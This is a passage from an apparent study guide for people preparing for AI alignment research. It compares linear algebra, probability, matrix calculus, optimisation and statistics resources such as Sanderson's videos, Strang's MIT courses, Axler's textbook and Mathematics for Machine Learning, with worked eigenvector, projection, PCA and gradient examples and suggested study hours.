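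Programs can simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. To stop the simulations from nesting forever, each program sometimes acts without simulating. If it does so with probability 0.1, a chain of simulations contains ten program runs on average.

The sentence ψ is a fixed point, something that a rule leaves unchanged. Fixed points of functions are also common in the theory of agents. Suppose that publishing a forecast p of a bank run changes its probability to 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast is accurate only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. Any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, because its graph must meet the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Brouwer's theorem extends this result to more dimensions, and mathematicians use it and related theorems to prove that games have equilibria.

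Logical induction, another well-known result, combines logic with probability by assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Levine explains its criterion by treating these values as market prices at which no efficient trader who risks a limited amount should be able to make unlimited profits.

Logic is nevertheless a small part of current theoretical work. Levine describes eight open problems for mathematicians new to the field, and only the one on the bounded version of Löb's theorem is mainly about logic. The others are in probability, algebra, analysis and geometry. A newcomer to the theory of agents should know what a formal proof is, why some questions are undecidable, and how fixed-point arguments work, but needs a full course in logic only for problems like FairBot.

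### The RAISE prerequisites course

In 2018 and 2019, people considered logic a much more central part of what a newcomer should learn. RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* concentrated on logic and related subjects because it followed the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the best-known group in agent foundations. RAISE planned to add machine learning later.

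The free online lessons assigned sections of textbooks and provided exercises with solutions, which many textbooks lack. The first level had 45 pages of reading and could take ten hours for someone who had never studied logic. RAISE later divided it into smaller parts and advised students to skip the additional problems unless they needed more practice. Later lessons covered proof by induction and a simple model of computation based on an abacus.

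One reader on LessWrong doubted that this was enough. The reader pointed out that the prerequisites came from the first two years of a computer science degree, while others who had prepared for MIRI's kind of research had gone deeper, studying subjects such as linear algebra and analysis. A RAISE developer replied that students should finish the wider curriculum almost as well prepared as if they had read the research papers. RAISE was still testing whether average students would get that far or only the best ones.

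## Learning linear algebra from 3Blue1Brown, Strang and Axler

People teaching themselves linear algebra often hear about three free online resources: animated videos by Grant Sanderson, who publishes as 3Blue1Brown; a recorded MIT course by Gilbert Strang; and a textbook by Sheldon Axler. The videos take about three hours, while the course and the book can each take well over a hundred hours with exercises.

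### The 3Blue1Brown videos

Sanderson studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford, then made videos and exercises for Khan Academy. He released most of his series, *Essence of Linear Algebra*, in August and September 2016. The series has 16 chapters, including two he added in 2019 and 2021. The playlist runs about three hours, and Sanderson's website has written versions of the lessons.

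Sanderson treats a matrix as a way of moving every point in space, an idea he introduces in chapter 3. In chapter 4, he explains matrix multiplication as one movement followed by another. He covers dot products in chapter 9, change of basis in chapter 13 and eigenvectors in chapter 14. In 3Blue1Brown's *Essence of linear algebra preview*, he says that many students learn to compute with matrices without understanding what the results mean. Because computers can do the calculations, he concentrates on the meaning. He aims to give viewers intuitions that will make their later study more productive, rather than to teach the whole subject.

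The series has no problem sets. The written lesson on eigenvectors, for instance, has only three short questions and a puzzle. The questions are well chosen, because one matrix has two real eigenvalues (5 and 1), one has none, and one has a single eigenvalue (−2), but most learners will need many more to become fluent. In 3Blue1Brown's *Recommendations* (2020), Sanderson, writing about learning in general, said there is "no substitute for practice" for people who care about long-term retention and deeper understanding, and sent readers to Khan Academy, Brilliant and other sites for problems.

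Combining the videos with another site's problems can be awkward. The person who started the LessWrong thread *What exercises go best with 3 blue 1 brown's Linear Algebra* had switched between the videos and Brilliant, found that they explained topics differently and in a different order, and eventually gave up. A beginner will probably do better with one main source that has its own exercises. One reply argued that moving between presentations is good practice for applying the subject later, which may be true for someone who knows the basics.

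Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown series *Neural Networks* includes chapters from 2017 on gradient descent and backpropagation, and chapters from 2024 on transformers, attention and how a model might store facts. The chapter on facts ends with superposition, so the later videos help connect the linear algebra series to interpretability.

### Strang's MIT courses

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear Algebra* (2011), numbered 18.06SC, is a version of Strang's MIT course 18.06 for independent study. It has 35 lectures by Strang and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Professor Strang's Related Courses on OCW*, 36 short videos in which teaching assistants solve problems. It also includes lecture summaries, as well as problem sets and exams with solutions.

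MIT expects its students to spend about 150 hours on the course, more than half of that time on assignments and preparation for class. Multivariable calculus is a formal prerequisite for them, but people studying alone can follow the lectures without any calculus. They should be comfortable with vectors, matrices and three-dimensional coordinates, all of which Strang reviews.

The first of the three units covers systems of linear equations and the vector spaces associated with a matrix. The second covers least squares (finding the best approximate solution when no exact one exists), determinants and eigenvalues. The third covers positive definite matrices, which describe bowl-shaped functions like those in optimisation, and several applications. Strang emphasises topics that other disciplines use.

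The suggested readings come from Strang's *Introduction to Linear Algebra*, which learners have to buy. The lecture summaries are free. MIT OpenCourseWare also lists free notes that Strang wrote in 2020 and 2021, when MIT moved classes online.

In spring 2018, Strang taught a later course, *Matrix Methods in Data Analysis, Signal Processing, and Machine Learning* (18.065), for students who already knew some linear algebra. Its videos are free too. He reaches singular value decomposition (SVD) in the sixth lecture and low-rank approximation in the seventh, then moves on to statistics, optimisation and neural networks.

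### Axler's textbook

Axler wrote *Linear Algebra Done Right* for undergraduate mathematics majors and graduate students taking a second course in linear algebra. The fourth edition came out in late 2023. The book has nine chapters, 390 pages and over 750 exercises, but few applications. About 400 institutions have adopted it.

The PDF on Axler's website is a better choice than the Springer or Kindle version. *Linear Algebra Done Right, fourth edition* lists the errors he had corrected by May 2026, which are still in those two versions. Most are trivial, but one theorem had its two vector spaces swapped, which could hold a beginner up for an hour.

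Axler requires only mathematical maturity, and his first pages show why he requires it. He defines a vector space by a list of rules, so a vector can be a function or a polynomial as well as a list of numbers. Axler, in *Introduction*, a set of slides for the book, proves from these rules that the number 0 times any vector u is the zero vector:

0u = (0 + 0)u = 0u + 0u

Subtracting 0u from both sides leaves 0 = 0u. Writing u as a list of numbers and multiplying each entry by 0 would not be a valid proof, because some vectors are not lists. A student who finds this distinction pointless will probably find the rest of the book frustrating.

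Self-taught readers can't get Axler's official solutions, which he gives only to instructors, but according to the LessWrong thread, one reader did nearly all the exercises and linked to solutions. Language models can also help with ordinary questions. Sanderson says in *About* that they are quite good with standard mathematics, but that people should always check their answers.

The other problem is that Axler does not teach row reduction. One reviewer quoted in the thread thought a complete beginner could still start with the book. That seems plausible for someone who already writes proofs, but other beginners would have to learn proof-writing and linear algebra at the same time.

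### Finding the eigenvectors of one matrix

The differences are easiest to see on a single task, such as finding the eigenvectors of the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). These are the non-zero vectors that stay on their own line when multiplied by A.

In 3Blue1Brown's *Eigenvectors and eigenvalues*, Sanderson begins with a picture of this matrix moving the plane. It sends (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so both vectors stay on their original lines, with the first stretched by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 2. Most vectors leave their lines, as when (0, 1) goes to (1, 2) and (1, 1) goes to (4, 2). The eigenvectors are the non-zero multiples of (1, 0), with eigenvalue 3, and of (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2.

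Someone who remembers this picture can explain what an eigenvector is and check whether a given vector is one. They can also see why an eigenvector of a three-dimensional rotation gives the rotation's axis. The picture alone doesn't show how to find (1, −1), or how to be sure there are no other eigenvectors.

For this, Sanderson and Strang both use the determinant. If Av = λv, then (A − λI)v = 0, so the matrix A − λI sends a non-zero vector to zero. A matrix can do this only if it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, which means that it multiplies areas by 0 and has a determinant of 0. The determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, which gives the equation

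(3 − λ)(2 − λ) − 1 × 0 = 0

Its solutions are 3 and 2, so A has no other eigenvalues. For λ = 2, the matrix A − 2I has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). It sends (x, y) to zero when x + y = 0, so the eigenvectors are the non-zero multiples of (1, −1). For λ = 3, the matrix A − 3I has rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), so y must be 0 and the eigenvectors are the non-zero multiples of (1, 0).

Sanderson's written lesson briefly shows how to find eigenvalues, although one commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that he never explains it. The lesson leaves out the full details of the computation. Strang's students practise such calculations in problem sets, so they are much more likely to be able to handle an unfamiliar matrix.

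Both teachers then use the eigenvectors as a new basis. If X is the matrix whose columns are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and D is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), then

A = XDX⁻¹ and A¹⁰⁰ = XD¹⁰⁰X⁻¹

In the new basis, applying A a hundred times multiplies one coordinate by 3¹⁰⁰ and the other by 2¹⁰⁰. Converting back gives A¹⁰⁰, with rows (3¹⁰⁰, 3¹⁰⁰ − 2¹⁰⁰) and (0, 2¹⁰⁰), without a hundred matrix multiplications.

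### Axler's proof without determinants

Axler instead starts by proving that eigenvalues must exist. On the same matrix, the proof begins with any non-zero vector, such as v = (0, 1), and applies A to it twice:

v = (0, 1), Av = (1, 2), A²v = (5, 4)

Three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent, which means that some combination of them equals zero without every coefficient being zero. In this case

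A²v − 5Av + 6v = 0

The polynomial z² − 5z + 6 factors as (z − 2)(z − 3), so the equation becomes (A − 2I)(A − 3I)v = 0. If neither A − 2I nor A − 3I sent any non-zero vector to zero, applying both to v could not give zero. So at least one of them sends some non-zero vector to zero, which means that 2 or 3 is an eigenvalue of A.

In n dimensions, the same argument uses the n + 1 vectors v, Av, …, Aⁿv, which must be linearly dependent. The coefficients of that dependence again form a polynomial. It factors completely over the complex numbers, so every square matrix has at least one complex eigenvalue.

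Axler's slides for the book, *Existence of Eigenvalues*, include examples of what goes wrong without these conditions. A quarter turn of the plane sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Two quarter turns send any vector v to −v, so the polynomial is z² + 1, which has no real linear factors, and the quarter turn has no real eigenvalues. In infinitely many dimensions, the proof fails because the list of vectors may never become linearly dependent. For example, multiplying a nonzero polynomial by z raises its degree, so the result is never a scalar multiple of the original.

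A student who works through this can say which assumption each step uses and what happens if it fails. The student may still be unable to compute an eigenvector. Willis (2005), in *Eigenvalues by row operations*, makes this criticism of an earlier paper in which Axler gave the proof, and describes a method by William McWorter and Leroy Meyers that turns it into a calculation. Applying only one factor to v gives

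(A − 3I)v = (1, 2) − (0, 3) = (1, −1)

Applying A − 2I to this result gives zero, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Applying A − 2I to v first instead gives (1, 0), an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Which eigenvalues the method finds can depend on the starting vector. If v is (1, 0), then Av = 3v, and the method finds only the eigenvalue 3.

### Do learners need determinants?

In *Down with Determinants!* (1994), Axler argues that determinants are difficult and unintuitive, and that the usual proof hides why eigenvalues exist. He looked through more than fifty linear algebra textbooks at a mathematics conference and found only one that proved their existence without determinants. He notes that computer programs calculate eigenvalues without them. The calculation with (3 − λ)(2 − λ) is therefore good for understanding small examples, but nobody would use it on a matrix from a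 language model.

In *Linear Algebra and Differential Equations*, a page for a Harvard course, Knill (2007) replied that Axler's proposal had not caught on and listed reasons to keep determinants. They measure how a matrix changes volumes and whether it reverses orientation, and they directly link eigenvalues to the vectors that A − λI sends to zero. They also matter in physics and several branches of geometry. The two approaches can coexist, and some teachers have adopted Axler's proof. For example, Tulsiani (2025) uses it in *Mathematical Toolkit*, a set of course lecture notes.

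Axler himself accepts that undergraduates need determinants for one purpose, changing variables in multivariable integrals. Singular learning theorists do this when they calculate learning coefficients, so anyone heading for that work should learn determinants properly. In interpretability, a rough idea of what determinants measure is usually enough.

### Singular values and other topics for interpretability

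Interpretability researchers use SVD more often than eigenvectors, but Sanderson's series has no chapter on it. The same matrix shows how much a learner would miss. Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5). The determinant method gives

(9 − μ)(5 − μ) − 9 = 0

The solutions are μ = 7 ± √13, about 10.61 and 3.39, so the singular values are about 3.26 and 1.84. They differ from the eigenvalues, 3 and 2, because the eigenvectors of A are not perpendicular. The matrix stretches the unit vector (0.88, 0.47) by a factor of about 3.26, more than it stretches either eigenvector. Keeping only the part of the decomposition with singular value 3.26 gives the closest rank-one matrix, with rows of about (2.75, 1.47) and (0.83, 0.45).

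Axler gives the theory behind this calculation. AᵀA is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, so by the spectral theorem it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Axler derives SVD from this theorem, and the fourth edition of *Linear Algebra Done Right* covers SVD at greater length than earlier editions. Strang lists SVD last among the topics for 18.06SC, so people who quit the course halfway won't reach it. They can get more practice with it in 18.065.

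The courses also cover projection in different depth. Sanderson explains how a dot product projects a vector onto a line, which is enough to remove one direction from an activation. In the earlier probe example, the activation (3, 2, 5) had a dot product of 4 with w = (2, −1, 0). Since w · w = 5, subtracting 4/5 of w leaves (1.4, 2.8, 5), whose dot product with w is 0. Removing several directions at once requires projection onto a plane or a larger subspace, which Strang covers in detail along with least squares.

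| Topic | Sanderson's series | Strang's courses | Axler's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | One chapter, with pictures | Late in 18.06SC | With proofs |
| Projection | Onto a line | In depth, with exercises | With proofs |
| Low rank | Explains rank, not approximation | Rank in 18.06SC, approximation in 18.065 | With proofs |
| SVD | None | End of 18.06SC, early in 18.065 | Long treatment, with proofs |
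| Nearly perpendicular directions in many dimensions | Only in the transformer videos | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic |

Strang starts with equations and row reduction and puts linear transformations next to last. Interpretability researchers think of matrices as transformations from the start. Sanderson's early chapters teach that view, so they are good preparation for Strang's lectures.

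### How universities use them

University teachers mostly recommend the videos as a supplement. Illinois Wesleyan University suggests only "the first four videos (plus maybe chapter 8)" to students preparing for deep learning, and considers the series better suited to a linear algebra course. The first four chapters end with matrix multiplication, and chapter 8 covers nonsquare matrices. This selection is sensible for someone who wants to write neural-network code, but it is too short for interpretability because it omits dot products, change of basis and eigenvectors.

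Université Paris-Saclay's *Get Ready*, a page for students entering a master's programme in AI, recommends the whole series alongside a 26-page review and a 19-hour online course. It lists the series as about two hours long, but the actual length is about three. The University of Gothenburg uses the videos as supporting material to give students an overview in one module of a graduate mathematics course for researchers.

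Axler's book comes later in a degree. The *Preface* (2025) to course notes from Grand Valley State University says they loosely follow Axler and are for students in their third semester of linear algebra. This matches Axler's own description of the book and gives most self-taught learners a reason not to start with it.

### A suggested order, with hours

The estimates below assume a learner who knows school algebra and has never taken linear algebra. MIT's figure of 150 hours for 35 lectures, including exercises, is about 4.3 hours per lecture.

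For someone who wants to use linear algebra, for instance to run interpretability experiments:

- **Sanderson, about 5 hours.** Watch chapters 1 to 9, 13 and 14, answer the questions in the written lessons, and draw the pictures for a few other matrices.
- **Strang's 18.06SC, about 65 hours.** Choose about 15 lectures on subspaces, projections, least squares, eigenvalues, symmetric matrices, SVD and change of basis, and do the matching problems before looking at the solutions.
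- **SVD in practice, about 10 hours.** Watch the lectures on SVD and low-rank approximation in 18.065, then reproduce the numbers above in code and try the same functions on larger matrices.

This adds up to about 80 hours. Someone who took a course years ago could start with Strang's exams and study only the topics they get wrong, which might take 15 or 20 hours.

A learner who wants to prove things should also start with about 5 hours of the videos, then spend about 20 on five of Strang's early lectures to learn the row reduction that Axler leaves out. Axler should then be the main text. His first seven chapters, which include SVD, take up about 300 pages. At six pages an hour, reading them takes 50 hours. Doing 250 exercises at an average of 20 minutes each takes another 83, although some proofs will take a whole evening. The total is nearly 160 hours.

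Chapter 8 contains finer results about the structure of matrices, and readers preparing for most kinds of alignment work can leave it for later. Future learning theorists should read the part of chapter 9 on determinants, then practise changing variables in integrals.

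## Mathematics for Machine Learning and the resources for probability, calculus and optimisation

People who learn linear algebra from Sanderson, Strang or Axler still need to learn most of their probability, calculus and optimisation elsewhere. *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, a free textbook, covers all four subjects in about 240 pages. More specialised books and notes take longer but give more practice.

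### A textbook in two parts

*Mathematics for Machine Learning* (Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, Cambridge University Press, April 2020) covers the mathematics that readers need for other machine learning textbooks. The authors still correct errors in the free online PDF, so it is a better choice than the printed copy.

The first part has six chapters of mathematics: linear algebra, analytic geometry (lengths, angles and projections), matrix decompositions, vector calculus, probability, and optimisation. After a chapter on models and data, the second part applies this mathematics to four methods:

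- Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.
- PCA finds the directions along which data vary most.
- Gaussian mixture models describe data as coming from several overlapping bell curves.
- Support vector machines separate two classes with the widest possible gap.

The mathematics chapters end with pen-and-paper exercises, and the applications come with programming notebooks. The linear algebra chapter has 20 exercises, far fewer than Axler, though many have several parts.

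*Mathematics for Machine Learning* assumes only school mathematics, including some contact with derivatives, integrals and vectors in two or three dimensions. It is written for undergraduates, evening learners and people taking online courses. The book should help people who combine existing machine learning tools understand the limits of those tools. For people who invent new methods, it offers only an overview of more technical books. In terms of the four levels, it takes readers from using mathematics to deriving standard results.

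### From inner products to principal components

The chapters on projection, regression and PCA show how the two parts fit together. In chapter 3, the authors define an inner product as a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The rule must be linear in each vector and give the same result in either order, and the inner product of any non-zero vector with itself must be positive. The dot product is one such rule. Another is

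⟨x, y⟩ = 2x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

The choice of rule determines lengths and angles. With the dot product, (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular. With the other rule, their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1 and each has length √3, so the angle between them has cosine −1/3 and is about 109.5 degrees. Interpretability researchers see the same effect when a change of basis alters the cosine similarities between features.

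The projection of a vector x onto a line is the point on the line closest to x. The difference between x and that point is perpendicular to the line. If the line runs along b, the projection is λb for some number λ, so

b · (x − λb) = 0, which gives λ = (b · x)/(b · b)

For a plane or a larger subspace, the authors make the basis vectors the columns of a matrix B and write λ for the list of coordinates. The condition becomes

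BᵀBλ = Bᵀx

In one of the book's examples, x is (6, 0, 0) and the columns of B are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The equations are 3λ₁ + 3λ₂ = 6 and 3λ₁ + 5λ₂ = 0, so λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = −3. The projection is 5(1, 1, 1) − 3(0, 1, 2) = (5, 2, −1). The remainder, (1, −2, 1), has a dot product of 0 with both columns, as required.

Chapter 9 of *Mathematics for Machine Learning* derives linear regression from maximum likelihood. It assumes that each observation is a linear prediction plus noise that follows a bell curve. The logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so the most likely parameters are those with the smallest total squared error. The formula for these parameters is the same as the formula for projection.

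The projection example is also a regression problem with the same numbers. Suppose the measurements are 6, 0 and 0 at inputs of 0, 1 and 2. The column (1, 1, 1) stands for a constant and (0, 1, 2) for the inputs. The best line starts at 5 and falls by 3 at each step, so it predicts 5, 2 and −1. Its total squared error is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, the smallest possible for any line.

In regression, the inputs fix the subspace. PCA searches for the best one. Let S be the covariance matrix of data whose average is zero. The variance of the data along a unit vector b is bᵀSb. To maximise it while keeping the length of b at 1, the authors use a Lagrange multiplier λ and look for a point where the derivative of

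bᵀSb + λ(1 − bᵀb)

is zero. This gives Sb = λb, so b is an eigenvector of S, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For the four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), S has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). Its eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5, so the direction (1, 1) accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

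Mathematics for Machine Learning then reaches the same answer by minimising the average squared distance between the points and their projections. By Pythagoras' theorem, a point's squared length is the squared length of its projection plus the squared distance between the point and its projection. The points' lengths are fixed, so a larger variance along the subspace means a smaller average squared distance.

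The PCA chapter uses bases, projections, eigenvalues, Gaussian distributions and constrained optimisation, and refers readers to the earlier section on each. Showing how these topics combine is the book's main strength, because separate courses rarely do so. Readers should note that this chapter stores data points as the columns of a matrix, while the usual convention is to store them as rows.

### Too fast for a first course

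*Mathematics for Machine Learning* acknowledges that its style may seem terse and encourages readers to persevere. The American Institute of Mathematics' page on the book says it is terse because it describes results it will need later instead of building the theory from the ground up. The page also calls the set of homework exercises limited, although an online repository has more, with solutions.

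At six pages an hour, reading the mathematics chapters would take about 40 hours, without exercises. That is very little time for material that universities usually spread over several courses. The probability chapter has about 50 pages and goes from the formal definition of a probability space to the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve. Someone new to probability would likely need another source to follow it.

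Universities use the book with students who already know some of the mathematics. Rutgers' *MATH 495*, a course on the mathematics of AI, requires the book, but students must first have taken linear algebra. Columbia lists it as a reference for a course that assumes linear algebra, multivariable calculus, and probability and statistics, and warns that the course does not replace them. Deng's *Syllabus* (2025), for another Columbia course taught in summer 2025, lists the book only as optional reading. These courses expect more preparation than the book does, which seems right given how few exercises it has.

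Deng's course also had a project that people studying alone could copy. Students chose a machine learning paper in the first week, tried to read all of it and wrote an evaluation. In the final week they read it again and wrote a second evaluation. Someone preparing for alignment work could do this with a paper from their chosen strand to find out which mathematics they still need to learn to follow it.

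The book omits much of what people need for work on language models. It covers backpropagation, but not transformers, reinforcement learning, confidence intervals or significance tests. A reader who finishes it can derive the gradient of a loss, but will not have seen a policy gradient or learned how to compare two benchmark scores. Logistic regression, a common way to train linear probes, appears only briefly in the further reading for chapter 9. Two of the four applications, mixture models and support vector machines, come up less often in alignment research and can wait.

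Readers can take the book out of order, for example by starting with PCA and turning back to Lagrange multipliers when they need them. *Mathematics for Machine Learning* warns that people who work backwards may lack a firm grasp of the underlying material, while those who start at the beginning tend to forget definitions whose purpose they can't yet see.

### Probability from Blitzstein and Hwang

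*Introduction to Probability* (Blitzstein and Hwang, 2019) is 634 pages long and grew out of a Harvard course. The second edition is free to read online, but according to edX, the free version can't be downloaded.

Harvard's *Statistics 110* includes 34 recorded lectures by Joe Blitzstein from autumn 2011 and about 250 practice problems with detailed solutions. The prerequisites are single-variable calculus and familiarity with matrices. One set of problems is grouped by theme, so students know which idea to apply, but they have to work that out themselves in the homework and exam problems. Harvard also links to an edX version that complements the lectures with animations and interactive features.

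A result from lecture 27 shows why the course is useful for evaluation. Blitzstein calls it Eve's law:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The total variance of Y is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. In the earlier test, a model gets every easy question right and 60 per cent of the hard ones. If each attempt at a hard question is independent, the variance within groups is 0 for easy questions and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for hard ones, which averages 0.12. The groups' averages are 1 and 0.6, and their variance is 0.04. The total is 0.16, which matches the variance calculated from the model's overall score of 80 per cent, 0.8 × 0.2.

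In Wang's terms, the 0.12 is prediction noise and the 0.04 is data noise.

Routledge's page for *Introduction to Probability* lists Markov chains and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods related to the one researchers use to estimate learning coefficients, in the book's contents. Each chapter ends with simulations in R, a statistical language, which Python users will have to translate. The main gap is statistical inference. The book covers the distributions behind common significance tests but has no chapter on testing or confidence intervals.

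A learner short of time could watch lectures 4 to 10, 12 to 14, 21, 23 and 25 to 29, which is half the course. They cover conditioning, expectation, variance, the normal and Beta distributions, covariance and the central limit theorem. Doing half of the practice problems, at 20 minutes each, would take about another 40 hours.

### Matrix calculus by components and by differentials

First calculus courses rarely cover derivatives with respect to vectors and matrices. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) takes about 30 pages to explain the part that neural networks require. It assumes one course in calculus and some familiarity with neural networks. Parr and Howard recommend learning to train networks first, which they say doesn't require this material.

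Paige Bright, Alan Edelman and Steven Johnson go much further in *Matrix Calculus (for Machine Learning and Beyond)*, the 2025 notes for a short MIT course. The notes are for undergraduates who know elementary calculus and linear algebra, and they cover the derivatives of inverses and determinants, automatic differentiation and second derivatives.

The two texts use different methods, and the derivative of a quadratic form shows the difference. Let f(x) = xᵀAx, where A has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3). Parr and Howard's general advice is to reduce a vector expression to ordinary numbers, differentiate each part and put the results back together. Multiplying out gives

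f = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂²

The partial derivative is 2x₁ + 2x₂ with respect to x₁ and 2x₁ + 6x₂ with respect to x₂. These are the entries of (A + Aᵀ)x, since A + Aᵀ has rows (2, 2) and (2, 6).

To prove this for any square matrix, one writes f as the sum of xᵢAᵢⱼxⱼ over all i and j. In the derivative with respect to xₖ, the terms with xₖ on the left contribute the k-th entry of Ax, and those with xₖ on the right contribute the k-th entry of Aᵀx. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a free textbook, works through the same example by components.

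The MIT notes treat a derivative as a linear rule that turns a small change in the input into a small change in the output. Their approach keeps vectors and matrices whole, and relies on a product rule:

d(MN) = (dM)N + M(dN)

For the quadratic form, this gives

df = (dx)ᵀAx + xᵀA dx

The first term is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀdx. Adding the two terms gives df = xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)dx. The gradient is the vector whose dot product with dx is df, so it is again (A + Aᵀ)x. At x = (1, 2), f is 17 and the gradient is (6, 14). Raising x₁ by 0.01 increases f by 0.0601, close to the predicted 0.06.

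For a two-dimensional example, the component method is just as easy and probably clearer. Differentials save more work when the variable is a matrix. Suppose a layer has the loss L = ½‖Wx − y‖², and write e for the error Wx − y. The product rule gives

dL = eᵀ(dW)x

so the derivative for the weight in row i and column j is eᵢxⱼ, and the full gradient is the matrix exᵀ. In the two-class training step, the gradient for the weights had this form too, with (−0.731, 0.731) as the error and (1, 2) as the input.

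The derivative of an inverse shows the advantage best. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity matrix, which never changes, the product rule gives (dM)M⁻¹ + M d(M⁻¹) = 0, and therefore

d(M⁻¹) = −M⁻¹(dM)M⁻¹

For a 3 × 3 matrix, the component method means differentiating nine separate fractions. Researchers use differentials in their derivations. For example, *A Probabilistic Basis for Low-Rank Matrix Learning* (2025) has a short refresher on them in an appendix. It also explains how to get back to components by replacing dM with the matrix of M's derivatives with respect to one parameter. If that parameter is a single entry of M, this matrix has a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else.

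Parr and Howard write gradients as rows, while *Dive into Deep Learning* writes them as columns. Readers who use both should check the shape of every gradient, because a formula copied from one to the other may need transposing.

Parr and Howard's paper is enough for someone who wants to follow the gradients in a training paper. The MIT notes suit people who expect to derive gradients for new methods, especially ones that involve inverses or second derivatives, such as influence functions.

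### Boyd and Vandenberghe's two books

Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe offer free PDFs of both their textbooks. *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra* (2018) is the easier one. It uses little theory and applies least squares to many practical problems. It leaves out eigenvalues and singular value decomposition, so it is a poor main text for interpretability, but its chapters on fitting data and classification are good practice for working with probes.

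For example, one can label the two happy activations from the earlier probe example +1 and the two sad ones −1, then use least squares to find weights and a constant. The happy activations were (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and the sad ones were (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The solution fits all four labels exactly:

score = ⅔x₁ − ⅔x₂ − ⅔x₃ + ⅓

The earlier probe and the least-squares probe classify all four examples the same way. For the new activation (3, 2, 5), the earlier probe's answer is happy, but the least-squares probe scores it −7/3, which means sad.

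*Convex Optimization* (2004) is a graduate textbook of about 700 pages. It covers convex sets and functions, then duality and applications, then algorithms. *Resources*, an annotated reading list on a University of Alberta website, calls it the standard reference and also lists recorded lectures from Stanford. The most useful chapters for alignment are those on convex functions, duality and unconstrained minimisation. The last of these explains how a function's curvature limits the speed of gradient descent. Most people can leave the rest until a project requires it. *Mathematics for Machine Learning* has a much shorter introduction to Lagrange multipliers and convexity.

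### Statistics for experiments

None of these books prepares a reader to report an evaluation properly. Larry Wasserman's *All of Statistics* (2004), which *Resources* also recommends, covers most of what is missing. Wasserman wrote it for people who want to learn probability and statistics quickly, including computer scientists with little background in either. It covers confidence intervals, significance tests, multiple testing, Bayesian inference, causal inference and graphical models. One example compares two prediction algorithms on the same test set, the paired comparison that evaluators need.

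It also teaches the bootstrap, a way to estimate a standard error by resampling the data. The earlier comparison between models A and B makes a good exercise. On 200 questions, B alone was right on 13, A alone was right on 5, and they tied on the other 182. A short program can draw 200 of these questions at random, allowing repeats, and record the difference between the two models' scores. After several thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the recorded differences should be about 2.1 percentage points, matching the paired formula.

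Wasserman's book is more than twenty years old and does not cover problems specific to language-model evaluations, such as groups of related questions. Miller's paper on error bars covers those and is short enough to read straight after Wasserman's chapters on the bootstrap and testing. Readers who have worked through Blitzstein's lectures can skip most of Wasserman's first five chapters, which review probability.

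### Coverage by topic

In the table, "taught" means the resource or its accompanying course provides exercises or programming tasks, "intro" means it explains the topic with little or no practice, and a dash means the topic is absent. The ratings are based mainly on chapter and lecture topics, so a topic marked with a dash may still be mentioned briefly. Strang's column combines his two courses, and Sanderson's includes his neural network videos.

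The subjects these resources leave out are mostly specific to language models or to theory. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook covers transformers, ARENA's exercises cover reinforcement learning, and Kosoy's reading list includes computability and learning theory.

| Topic | Sanderson | Strang | Axler | Deisenroth and colleagues | Blitzstein and Hwang | Parr and Howard | Bright and colleagues | Boyd, applied algebra | Boyd, convex optimisation | Wasserman |
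|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | intro | taught | taught | taught | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Projection and least squares | intro | taught | taught | taught | intro | – | – | taught | taught | taught |
| Singular value decomposition | – | taught | taught | taught | – | – | – | – | intro | – |
| High-dimensional geometry | intro | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
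| Conditioning, expectation, variance | – | intro | – | taught | taught | – | – | – | – | taught |
| Maximum likelihood | – | – | – | taught | – | – | – | – | taught | taught |
| KL divergence | – | – | – | – | intro | – | – | – | intro | intro |
| Confidence intervals and tests | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | taught |
| Graphical and causal models | – | – | – | intro | – | – | – | – | – | taught |
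| Chain rule and backpropagation | intro | intro | – | taught | – | intro | taught | intro | intro | – |
| Hessians and curvature | – | taught | – | intro | – | – | taught | – | taught | – |
| Gradient descent | intro | intro | – | taught | – | intro | intro | – | taught | – |
| Lagrange multipliers and duality | – | intro | – | taught | – | – | – | intro | taught | – |
| Policy gradients | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
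| Transformers | intro | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Logic and computability | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

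## What studies show about learning mathematics from videos, exercises and AI tutors

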